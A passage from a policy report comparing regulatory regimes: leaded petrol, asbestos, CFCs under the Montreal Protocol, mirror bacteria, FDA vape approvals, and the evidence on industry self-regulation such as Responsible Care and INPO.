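The 2009 law tries to deal with this. Before the FDA approves a new tobacco product, which now includes e-cigarettes, it has to consider the whole population, including smokers who might switch and non-smokers who might start. The FTC's test measured only the cigarette. In July 2025 the FDA authorized several of Juul's tobacco and menthol products. In August 2026 it added three from the newer Juul2 range, bringing the number of authorized e-cigarette products to 48 (Tobacco Reporter, *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products*, 2026). The FDA said that between 28.4% and 49.3% of smokers using the menthol version had switched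 completely after six weeks, compared with 19.9% to 34.6% for the tobacco flavour. Six weeks is a short time to judge whether someone has quit, and anyone who both smokes and vapes gets much less of the benefit.

The FDA has been less consistent about sweet flavours, which appeal most to children. On 5 May 2026 the FDA (2026) authorized four e-cigarettes made by Glas, a small Los Angeles company, including mango and blueberry, the first fruit flavours it had allowed. NDTV's *FDA Approval Of Fruit Flavoured Vapes Sparks Debate* reports that FDA staff acknowledged, in a memo published more than a month later, that these two flavours had not helped smokers significantly more than tobacco flavour did. Juul and NJOY had met that standard with menthol. FDA staff excused Glas from it because they thought few young people would use its devices, which users must unlock with an app that checks their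 age. The six-page memo did not give the number of smokers in the company's study. The equivalent document for Juul's menthol products ran to more than 90 pages and drew on research with 50,000 people.

The courts are also deciding how strict the FDA may be. *5th Circ. Backs FDA's Block On Vape Marketing* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the FDA's refusal to let two companies sell menthol e-cigarettes, agreeing that the benefit to adults did not outweigh the risk to minors. On 19 August the same court ruled that the agency's repeated rejections of flavoured products amounted to a rule, which it should have opened to public comment first. The ruling affects more than 1.2 million products, according to *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026). *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection* (Konnath,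 2026) reports that the judges told the FDA to rethink its policy or adopt it again by the proper procedure. They did not find that the products benefit public health.

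## What happened when permissive rules gave way to bans and phase-outs?

Leaded petrol, asbestos and ozone-depleting chemicals were each regulated permissively at first and restrictively later. Because the products stayed much the same while the rules changed, these cases show the effects of the rules more clearly than most. Under the permissive rules, use usually grew, and where it fell, it either recovered or declined slowly. Bans and phase-outs reduced use much more effectively, but evidence of harm was seldom enough to bring them about. Usually, leading firms also had to have an alternative to sell, or lawsuits had to make the old product too expensive.

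### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 researchers under Thomas Midgley at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. A penny's worth was enough to treat a gallon. Alcohol and benzene also worked. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) uses company papers to show that General Motors and its partner Standard Oil knew this while telling officials that lead had no substitute. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

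In October 1924, 5 of the 49 workers making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms, according to *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985). New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the fuel. The companies halted sales nationwide on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May the US Surgeon General held a conference on whether the fuel endangered the public.

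Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told the conference that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. He thought manufacturers should have to prove such a substance harmless before selling it. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the Ethyl Corporation, which marketed the additive, promised that the company would stop selling it as soon as anyone showed "an actual hazard". Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that this promise put the burden of proof on the critics. That burden was hard to meet because Kehoe's industry-funded laboratory did most of the research for the next forty years.

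The Surgeon General appointed seven scientists, who had about seven months to investigate. They studied 252 men in Ohio, mainly drivers and garage workers, some of whom used leaded petrol, and found no clear cases of lead poisoning among those who did. In January 1926, Howell, Chesney and colleagues concluded in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. They also warned that widespread use might create hazards they had not seen, and urged the government to keep studying the question. Sales resumed that summer.

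One committee member had estimated that traffic would expose people to about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. He relied on an Ethyl laboratory test that suggested 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. By the 1960s, city air contained more than 1 microgram per cubic metre, at least fifty times his estimate.

The committee recommended a limit of about 3 cubic centimetres (cc) of tetraethyl lead per gallon. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959) acknowledges that this figure was based on commercial practice, not health. No state adopted the proposed regulations, apparently because Ethyl's president promised to follow them voluntarily, which removed the pressure for state laws.

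The voluntary rules did make factories safer. By 1959 the Public Health Service knew of no further poisonings in making, blending or handling the additive, except among men who cleaned storage tanks. But the limit per gallon did not restrain total use. The average lead content of petrol for cars rose from about 0.03 cc per gallon in 1926 to 2.3 cc in 1956, without the industry having to exceed the limit. Annual consumption of the additive rose from 700,000 pounds soon after its launch to 510 million pounds in 1956.

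In 1958 Ethyl asked to raise the limit to 4 cc. A new committee met for two days, heard from the manufacturers, and called it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the studies recommended in 1926. It noted that some authorities thought people were already close to the most lead they could tolerate. It then approved the increase but asked the industry to proceed gradually.

Lewis (1985), in *Lead Poisoning*, an article in the Environmental Protection Agency's magazine, defends earlier officials by pointing out that scientists could not yet prove that lead from exhausts was harmful. Proof was lacking partly because the government had left the research to the companies.

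The 1926 report ended a halt in sales of leaded petrol, and in that sense enabled it. What would have happened without the report is less clear. Company directors were frightened in 1925, and New York City kept its ban for over three years. But Rosner and Markowitz found that most public health professionals thought it unfair to ban the additive without proof of harm. The most likely alternative may have been a patchwork of local bans, which would have encouraged refiners to use alcohol or benzene instead.

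### How the United States took the lead out

The United States began removing lead from petrol to control other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970, passed under strong public pressure, required car makers to cut three exhaust pollutants other than lead by 90%. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, wanted to meet the targets with catalytic converters. These use platinum to clean the exhaust, and lead ruins them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required unleaded petrol for new cars with converters, starting with 1975 models. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes the eventual phase-down largely to drivers replacing their old cars.

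The scientific case against lead was also growing. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that the typical level of lead in Americans' blood, which Kehoe had treated as normal, was at least 100 times the natural level. In 1973 the EPA added limits on the lead in all petrol, for health reasons, and Ethyl sued. A panel of federal judges sided with the company, but in 1976 the full appeals court reversed the decision. It held that the law was meant to be precautionary, so the EPA could act without the proof of actual harm that Kehoe had demanded.

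In 1981 the Reagan administration set out to relax the limits on lead in petrol. By then several large refiners had paid for equipment that let them make high-octane petrol with less lead, and they wanted to keep the rules and end the exemptions for their smaller competitors. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* notes that many of these refiners came from an industry that had opposed lead regulation since the 1920s. New health evidence arrived in 1982, and the EPA tightened the rules that October. It also let refiners who used less lead than the limit sell credits to those who used more, which made compliance cheaper for small refineries.

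| From | American limit on lead | How it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 3 cc of additive per gallon (about 3.2 grams of lead) | Voluntary, for each gallon |
| 1959 | 4 cc per gallon (about 4.2 grams) | Voluntary, for each gallon |
| Late 1979 | 0.8 grams per gallon, then 0.5 | Compulsory average over all petrol, for large refiners |
| Late 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon | Compulsory average over leaded petrol only |
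| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per gallon | The same |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per gallon | The same |
| 1996 | None allowed | Ban for road vehicles |

When EPA (1985) announced the cut to 0.1 grams, its administrator said lead in the environment was still a major public health problem. American use had peaked in the early 1970s, at 200,000 tons a year according to Kovarik, or more than 270,000 according to Nriagu. By 1995 it was below 2,000 tons.

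As lead was removed from petrol, the average blood lead level of American children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. According to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, 99.8% of young children tested between 1976 and 1980 had more than 5 micrograms. *Blood Lead Levels in Children Aged 1–5 Years* (Wheeler and Brown, 2013) reports that 2.6% were at or above 5 micrograms in 2007 to 2010. Manufacturers also took lead out of house paint and food cans in these years, so petrol does not account for the whole fall. But *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of studies from many countries, found that blood lead fell in every country examined as lead came out of petrol.

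Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after the first sale.

### Asbestos and "controlled use"

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist fire and strengthen cement. Inhaling the fibres can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually appears decades after exposure. In 1930 British inspectors reported lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined, and the next year Britain required factories to control their dust. World production was then under half a million tonnes a year, and it peaked at about 4.8 million tonnes in 1977.

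The early asbestos rules covered the dustiest factory jobs. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported mesothelioma in people who had only lived near the mines. By the early 1980s some governments were moving to ban asbestos, and Iceland did so in 1983. Producers responded by advocating *controlled use*, arguing that white asbestos, or chrysotile, was safe enough if employers kept dust below a limit and manufacturers locked the fibres into products such as cement. Canada, a leading exporter, promoted this approach through the Asbestos Institute, which the industry and the federal and Quebec governments set up in Montreal in 1984. The International Labour Organization adopted a similar approach in a 1986 convention, which prohibited blue asbestos and spraying but allowed other uses under controls.

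The doctrine had some scientific basis. White asbestos is less likely to cause mesothelioma than the blue and brown kinds, though all of them cause cancer, and modern mills were much less dusty than old ones. But controls in a mill did not protect people who handled the product later. Builders, electricians and plumbers sawed and drilled asbestos cement for decades after it left the factory, often without knowing what it was. In 1995 Julian Peto and colleagues reported that building workers were the largest group among British men dying of mesothelioma, and predicted that deaths would not peak until about 2020. Canada also exported nearly all its asbestos, much of it to poorer countries with few safety inspectors.

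The strongest test of the controlled-use doctrine was a trade dispute in which Canada had every reason to present the best available evidence for it. France banned asbestos from 1997, and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization that France could have protected its people through controlled use, with less restriction on trade. In 2001 the organization's appeal judges ruled for France. They held that a country may choose to stop a risk altogether, and that controlled use had not been shown to do this, particularly for building workers and people doing their own repairs.

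Controlled use probably slowed the decline of asbestos production, as low-tar cigarettes did for smoking. It did not cause the boom, because production had already peaked when the Asbestos Institute opened. As European countries banned asbestos, exporters sold more in Asia, and world production stayed near 2 million tonnes a year from the late 1990s until the early 2010s. In the early 2020s it was still more than 1 million tonnes, mostly from Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil. In 2006 the International Labour Organization resolved that nobody should use its 1986 convention to justify continued use of asbestos. Canada's last mines stopped work in 2011, and the country had almost no asbestos industry left when it banned the material in 2018.

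In the United States, lawsuits caused most of the decline in asbestos use. In 1973 a federal appeals court held manufacturers liable for failing to warn insulation workers, and thousands of claims followed. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. American consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than a tenth of that by 1990 without a general ban, much as utilities stopped ordering reactors without one. The EPA tried to ban most uses in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the rule two years later because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to reduce the risk.

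Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned white asbestos, the only kind still imported. The main remaining users were chlorine manufacturers, and the EPA gave some of them up to twelve years to convert their plants. In June 2025, under the Trump administration, the EPA told the court hearing the industry's challenge that it would reconsider the rule. It dropped that plan in July 2025, which left the ban in place while the case continued.

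### The ozone treaty

Midgley's other famous invention was also a safety improvement. Early refrigerators used poisonous or flammable gases, and in 1928 he and his colleagues found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were neither. CFCs made each refrigerator safer, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, advertised that it would stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they were a health hazard. Kehoe had made a similar promise about lead.

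Worried Americans stopped buying CFC spray cans before any national law restricted them, and some manufacturers switched to other propellants. The US government then banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. The European Community, whose companies made as much CFC as America's, chose weaker measures. In 1980 it asked for a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols and froze production capacity. Because capacity already exceeded output, the freeze left producers plenty of room to grow, as the 3 cc limit on lead had.

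The aerosol bans covered the most visible use of CFCs, as the 1963 test ban covered the most visible nuclear tests. Public concern faded, but other uses of CFCs kept growing. Figures reported by the main manufacturers show the trend for the two most common CFCs.

| Year | Approximate production |
|---|---|
| 1974 | 810,000 tonnes |
| 1982 | 600,000 tonnes |
| 1987 | 800,000 tonnes |

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. American CFC producers began supporting international limits in 1986, before anyone had established that CFCs were the cause. They expected new American rules, partly because an environmental group had sued the EPA, and did not want to face them while their European competitors were unregulated. DuPont had largely shelved its search for substitutes around 1980 because they would cost more than CFCs, but a treaty that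 made CFCs scarce would create a market for the substitutes.

Under the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, industrial countries agreed to freeze production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20% during the 1990s and by 50% by the end of the decade. These cuts would have slowed the build-up of chlorine in the atmosphere but not stopped it. The treaty worked because its members could speed up the cuts by a qualified majority, and the new dates bound everyone without another round of ratification. In March 1988 a scientific panel found that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

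Two other provisions gave countries reasons to join. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell to them either, so a country that refused to join lost most of its trade in these chemicals. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid the additional cost of converting their factories. China and India joined only after the members had agreed to the fund, which has since spent billions of dollars. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

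Production and use of the controlled chemicals have fallen by about 99% from their peak. In 2018 scientists detected an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC and traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. A UN-backed scientific assessment projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

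With CFCs, evidence of harm came first and public pressure second, but together they led only to the partial measures of the 1970s. Negotiators agreed on the treaty after the leading producers had changed their position, and commercial substitutes for many uses came after the treaty. The order was different for lead, because car makers needed unleaded petrol for their own reasons before the government had settled the health question.

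### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Katarzyna Adamala, warned their colleagues in *Science* against creating *mirror bacteria*, which did not yet exist. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

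Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and viruses that attack bacteria depend on shape too. The scientists concluded that a mirror bacterium might therefore evade much of the immunity of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. They thought building one would take at least a decade. Adamala had worked towards mirror cells herself but gave up the project.

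The group concluded that containment would not be enough. Researchers could weaken a mirror bacterium so that it needed nutrients found only in a laboratory, as the NIH guidelines of 1976 required for some recombinant strains. But the safeguard might fail, and somebody else could use the published method to build a strain without it. Marc Lipsitch had made a similar objection to experiments on influenza. The group recommended that scientists not create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe, and that funders announce they would not support the work.

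The scientists at Asilomar had also been unsure of the danger, but they let most experiments proceed under precautions. The mirror-life group wanted evidence about the danger before anyone built the organism. Building under containment makes sense if an accident would be small enough to learn from, but the group thought an escaped mirror bacterium might be impossible to recall.

The response to mirror life has so far been mostly advisory. Participants in the Asilomar anniversary meeting of February 2025 appealed against creating it. The British government's science office published an assessment of it that year, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The American funding ban of July 2026 would arguably cover a mirror bacterium, but not one built with private money.

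Not building mirror bacteria means giving up unusually little. No company sells them, and the most useful products, such as drugs made of mirror molecules that the body breaks down slowly, can be made by chemical synthesis, as Genentech's insulin gene was. In 1925, by contrast, General Motors and its partners were already selling leaded gasoline and expected large profits.

Scientists who agree that nobody should build a mirror cell disagree about whether anyone should build a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machine that cells use to build proteins. Ting Zhu, a chemist in China, has made mirror versions of the enzymes that copy genetic material, and he and others are working towards a mirror ribosome. It would make mirror drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also supply one of the main missing parts of a mirror cell.

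## Does voluntary self-regulation by an industry reduce harm?

The Ethyl Corporation's promise to follow voluntary limits on leaded petrol apparently spared it state laws, and the biologists at Asilomar wrote their own rules before Congress could. Neither case shows how much harm such rules prevent, because nobody can observe the same industry without them, and AI companies' voluntary commitments are too recent to test. The American chemical industry is a better test because some firms joined its safety programme and others didn't, and the larger plants in both groups had to report their toxic emissions to the government. Members seem to have polluted no less than non-members, though they may have had fewer serious accidents.

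### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

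The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as emergency planning and the safe transport of chemicals, but did not specify the results a company had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

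Economists had reasons to expect self-regulation to fail. A polluter might join to hide among cleaner firms, or sign the codes without following them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others. Other scholars thought that embarrassment in front of fellow executives, new values and shared know-how could change firms without penalties.

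King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 chemical plants, using the emissions that the plants reported to the EPA from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals with a lower legal threshold for reporting a spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

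Firms that polluted heavily for their branch were more likely to join, as were large and well-known firms. Members' scores then improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members', on a scale where the standard deviation among firms was 0.8. The gap in total emissions was larger. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2.

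King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left the programme, and the members' slower improvement in scores was no longer statistically significant. Few firms changed status after 1990, so this comparison had little data. The study gives no sign that the programme made its members cleaner, and only weak evidence that it made them worse.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, which the association could cite as real progress. Lenox told Duke's student newspaper that the main causes were public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have made non-members look bad, leading activists and regulators to press them harder. If so, it reduced non-members' pollution, which would make the programme look less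 effective in a comparison of members with non-members.

### Who chooses to join

Firms choose whether to join, so members and non-members may differ before the programme has any effect, a problem statisticians call *self-selection*. To use invented numbers, firms with old, dirty plants might cut their emissions by 2% a year on their own, while other firms cut theirs by 6%. If the firms with old plants join and the programme doubles their rate to 4%, members will still look worse than non-members. If the cleanest firms join instead, a programme that has no effect will look effective.

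In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias by looking for influences that made a firm join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might give Dow Chemical more reason to join, and when a company joins, all its plants do. Dow's Louisiana plant would then become a member for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana, so it could be compared with similar plants whose owners had less reason to join. This works only if Dow does not carry cleaner methods from New Jersey to Louisiana. The statistical checks did not contradict that assumption, but no test can prove it.

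Without the correction, members' plants emitted roughly 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than non-members' plants. With it, the gap was only 3% to 5% and could have been due to chance. The plausible range was from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so any benefit from the programme was probably small. When the two researchers enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. That increase equals nearly four years of reductions at the sample's average rate of about 4% a year.

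The estimates differ partly because the records are poor. King and Lenox had to work out the size of plants in earlier years from yearly changes in production, which companies reported inconsistently. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that a plant might report a 20% fall in output as 0.8, 8 or 80. Errors like that tend to hide real effects. The number of employees is also a rough substitute for output, since a plant that automates will seem to pollute more per worker. Still, none of these analyses found that members, on average, cut their pollution more than comparable outsiders. Studies of other voluntary pollution programmes disagree more, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list some that found a clear benefit.

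### Fewer accidents and a better reputation

The same programme looks better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that caused at least one death or three hospitalizations, as defined in their paper *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. They estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%, which implies a fall from about 4.3 to 1.3.

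That estimate relies on regulatory pressure over pollution, which pushed firms to join. The researchers assumed that this pressure did not itself prevent accidents, which is questionable because a manager under scrutiny for leaks may well repair the valves that cause explosions. When they instead matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% on the same base. Matching cannot adjust for unrecorded differences, such as how careful the managers already were. The true effect could be smaller than either estimate, but both indicate some benefit.

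The contrast is probably due to who bears the harm. An explosion kills a company's own workers, stops production and brings lawsuits, so managers have good reason to copy a competitor's better procedures. Pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Sharing know-how may be enough when the improvement also helps the firm, but it gives the firm no reason to take on costs for other people's benefit.

The programme also protected the industry's standing. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. Some of this protection may have been deserved if accidents were becoming rarer, but firms gained it whether or not they polluted less. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Michael Givel, who drew on the association's confidential papers and called the programme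 a publicity effort to stave off regulation. As in the experiments on voluntary programmes and demand for law, a whole industry can benefit considerably from a modest promise.

In response to criticism, the association replaced the codes with a new management system in 2002, and from 2005 it required independent auditors to certify members. King had recommended outside checks, and he wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his work with Lenox had helped the programme to "achieve its promise". But Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* compared changes in accidents at 1,136 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no statistically significant average effect. The study may have missed a real but modest benefit because serious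 accidents are rare. Auditors who check whether a company has a management system may also miss physical faults, such as a corroded pipe.

### Watching and threatening

Government inspectors may get firms to police themselves where paid auditors did not. Since the 1990s the EPA has reduced penalties for firms that find, report and fix their own violations, and in return these firms promise to keep policing themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied which industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act kept this promise. Facilities were more likely to keep it if inspectors often visited them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were also significantly less likely to keep it.

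In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky sums up the finding as regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". Short and Toffel's explanation is that a manager who volunteers comes to see self-policing as part of the job, while one who gives in to a threat sees it as a way to be left alone. Another possible explanation is that the EPA threatened the facilities it already had reason to distrust. Either way, the study measures which promises firms kept and provides little evidence of what the same firms would have done under ordinary enforcement.

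Toffel and Short's earlier paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, though the evidence was strong only for those with clean records. Regulators then inspected the self-policing facilities less. If frequent inspections make firms keep their commitments, an agency that rewards the commitment with fewer inspections may undo the benefit.

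### The nuclear operators

The nuclear industry built a much tougher system. After Three Mile Island, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants, and every American utility with a reactor joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team, including some people on loan from other utilities, to spend around two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews at work. It then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them to the utilities' chief executives at an annual meeting, where those with badly run plants have to face their peers.

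A poor INPO rating costs a plant's owner money as well as embarrassing it, because the utilities' mutual insurance company takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Since 1975 the Price-Anderson Act has also made every reactor owner contribute if damages from an accident anywhere in the country exceed the plant's private insurance. An accident at one plant might turn the public against the others as well. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, titled his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because of this shared risk.

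Rees judged INPO highly successful, but he didn't think peer pressure worked alone. King and Lenox quote his description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticized management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the two top executives left.

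American reactors ran better after 1979. The typical plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. But during the same years the NRC became stricter, operators gained experience, and owners closed about a dozen reactors, including some of the worst performers. Running a plant without interruptions was also profitable, especially once utilities had to compete on price. Every utility joined INPO at the start, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, a problem Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in programmes of this kind.

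These figures also measure reliability better than they measure the chance of a disaster. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant had been running steadily, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage.

### Plans for disasters nobody could manage

An industry can also promise to cope with accidents it fails to prevent. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called some of these promises "fantasy documents", meaning plans for events so large or unfamiliar that nobody had the experience to know whether the plans would work. He argued that planners make such events look manageable by comparing them to something they can handle. The US Postal Service, for instance, prepared change-of-address forms for the survivors of a nuclear war.

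Clarke's main cases were less absurd. New York refused to support the evacuation plan for Shoreham, a nuclear plant on Long Island, and the owner proposed that its own employees direct traffic and drive buses. The planners compared a reactor accident to floods and other emergencies in which people had left in good order. But at Three Mile Island, about 144,000 people fled after the governor advised only pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and Long Island has few roads for an evacuation.

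The oil companies' consortium at the port of Valdez, Alaska, had a state-approved plan for a 200,000-barrel spill that called for equipment on the scene within about five hours. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled roughly 260,000 barrels. The first barge of equipment took about fourteen hours to arrive, and crews recovered only a small fraction of the oil.

Clarke's cases show that companies write such plans without the means to carry them out, and that officials sometimes accept them. But he chose the cases because the plans were implausible, so they cannot show how common such plans are. The cases are also weak evidence that the plans let the activity continue. The Shoreham plan did not get the plant opened. Tankers had been leaving Valdez since 1977, and Alaska depended on oil revenue, so the state would probably not have stopped the tankers for lack of a better plan.

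A legal duty to plan does not guarantee a realistic plan either. Congress responded to the *Exxon Valdez* spill by requiring oil companies to prepare for a worst-case spill. When BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the company's plan for the region listed walruses among the local wildlife and named a scientist who had died several years earlier as an expert contact.

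### Which conditions have data behind them

Studies comparing many firms support only a few of the conditions for effective self-regulation. Firms are more likely to keep their promises if the government inspects them often and if they have a good record. Reformers most often recommend independent certification, but in the one programme where researchers could test its effect on accidents, they found no clear benefit.

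The evidence for rankings, insurance and shared liability comes only from INPO. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", because INPO had a regulator behind it and Responsible Care did not. But the nuclear industry also had far fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation shielded nuclear companies from much of the competition that might tempt a chemical firm to cut corners.

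Short and Toffel's results also complicate Rees's explanation. Rees stressed the NRC's power to punish, but the facilities Short and Toffel studied responded to inspection and kept their promises less often after explicit threats. The NRC could close a plant and also had inspectors working inside it every day, so we cannot tell from INPO's history which of the two made the utilities listen.

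## Which features separated rules that enabled growth from rules that constrained it?

By the early 1980s American reactor owners had peer inspections, shared insurance and government inspectors at every site, so their history alone cannot show which of these made them more careful. Comparing regimes helps a little, because they combined these features differently. Where an activity shrank, the rules usually set a falling limit on its total, or someone outside the activity successfully blocked it. Where it grew, the rules usually set a standard for each unit without limiting the total. Both patterns have exceptions, and in several cases demand or government money explains more than the rules do.

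The first column of the table gives the amount of activity under each regime, not the amount of harm. Every entry is a judgement.

| Regime and outcome | Who wrote the rules | Who could say no, and did | Stop rule | What the limit covered | Measure of harm | Burden of proof | Rules over time | Who paid for accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA from 1975: grew | Researchers, then their funder | Cambridge, for some months | None | Each experiment | Proxy (how closely the DNA's source was related to humans) | Researchers at first | Loosened | Untested |
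| High-containment laboratories from 2001: grew | Agencies that also ran or funded laboratories | Boston, until 2017; the White House, for some virus experiments | None before 2026 | Each room or experiment | Proxy (microbe and type of work) | Mostly critics | Tightened and loosened by turns | Rarely tested |
| US reactors to 1971: grew | The AEC, which also promoted reactors | Protesters, at two sites | None for the industry | Each reactor | A list of credible accidents | Applicants, to a low standard | Loosened on containment | Insurers, then taxpayers, up to a cap |
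| US reactors after 1971: orders ended in 1978 | The AEC, then a separate regulator | Courts and some states | None for the industry | Each reactor | Calculated odds | Applicants, to a higher standard | Tightened | Reactor owners jointly, up to a cap |
| 1963 test ban: members moved their tests underground | The governments that tested | Nobody, for underground tests, until 1992 | Ban on debris crossing borders, loosely observed | Total in the air (zero); no limit underground until 1974 | Direct (fallout) | Critics | Barely changed before 1974 | Mostly people living downwind |
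| Low-tar cigarettes, 1967 to 2008: smoking fell | The FTC, with a test from industry researchers | Nobody | None | Each cigarette (a rating, not a limit) | Proxy (machine-measured tar) | Critics | Unchanged | Mostly smokers |
| Leaded petrol, 1926 to about 1973: grew | Government advisers, copying commercial practice | New York City, for over three years | A company promise, never used | Each gallon | Proxy (lead per gallon) | Critics | Loosened | People exposed |
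| Leaded petrol after 1973: ended by 1996 | The EPA | The EPA, backed by a court | None, but dated cuts | Each gallon, then a ban | Direct (lead in blood) | Eased for the EPA in 1976 | Tightened | People exposed |
| Ozone chemicals from 1987: fell by about 99% | Governments, with producers' support | Treaty members, by majority vote | None, but dated cuts | Each country's total | Tonnes produced, checked against air samples | Eased for governments | Tightened | People exposed |

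### Limits on each unit and limits on the total

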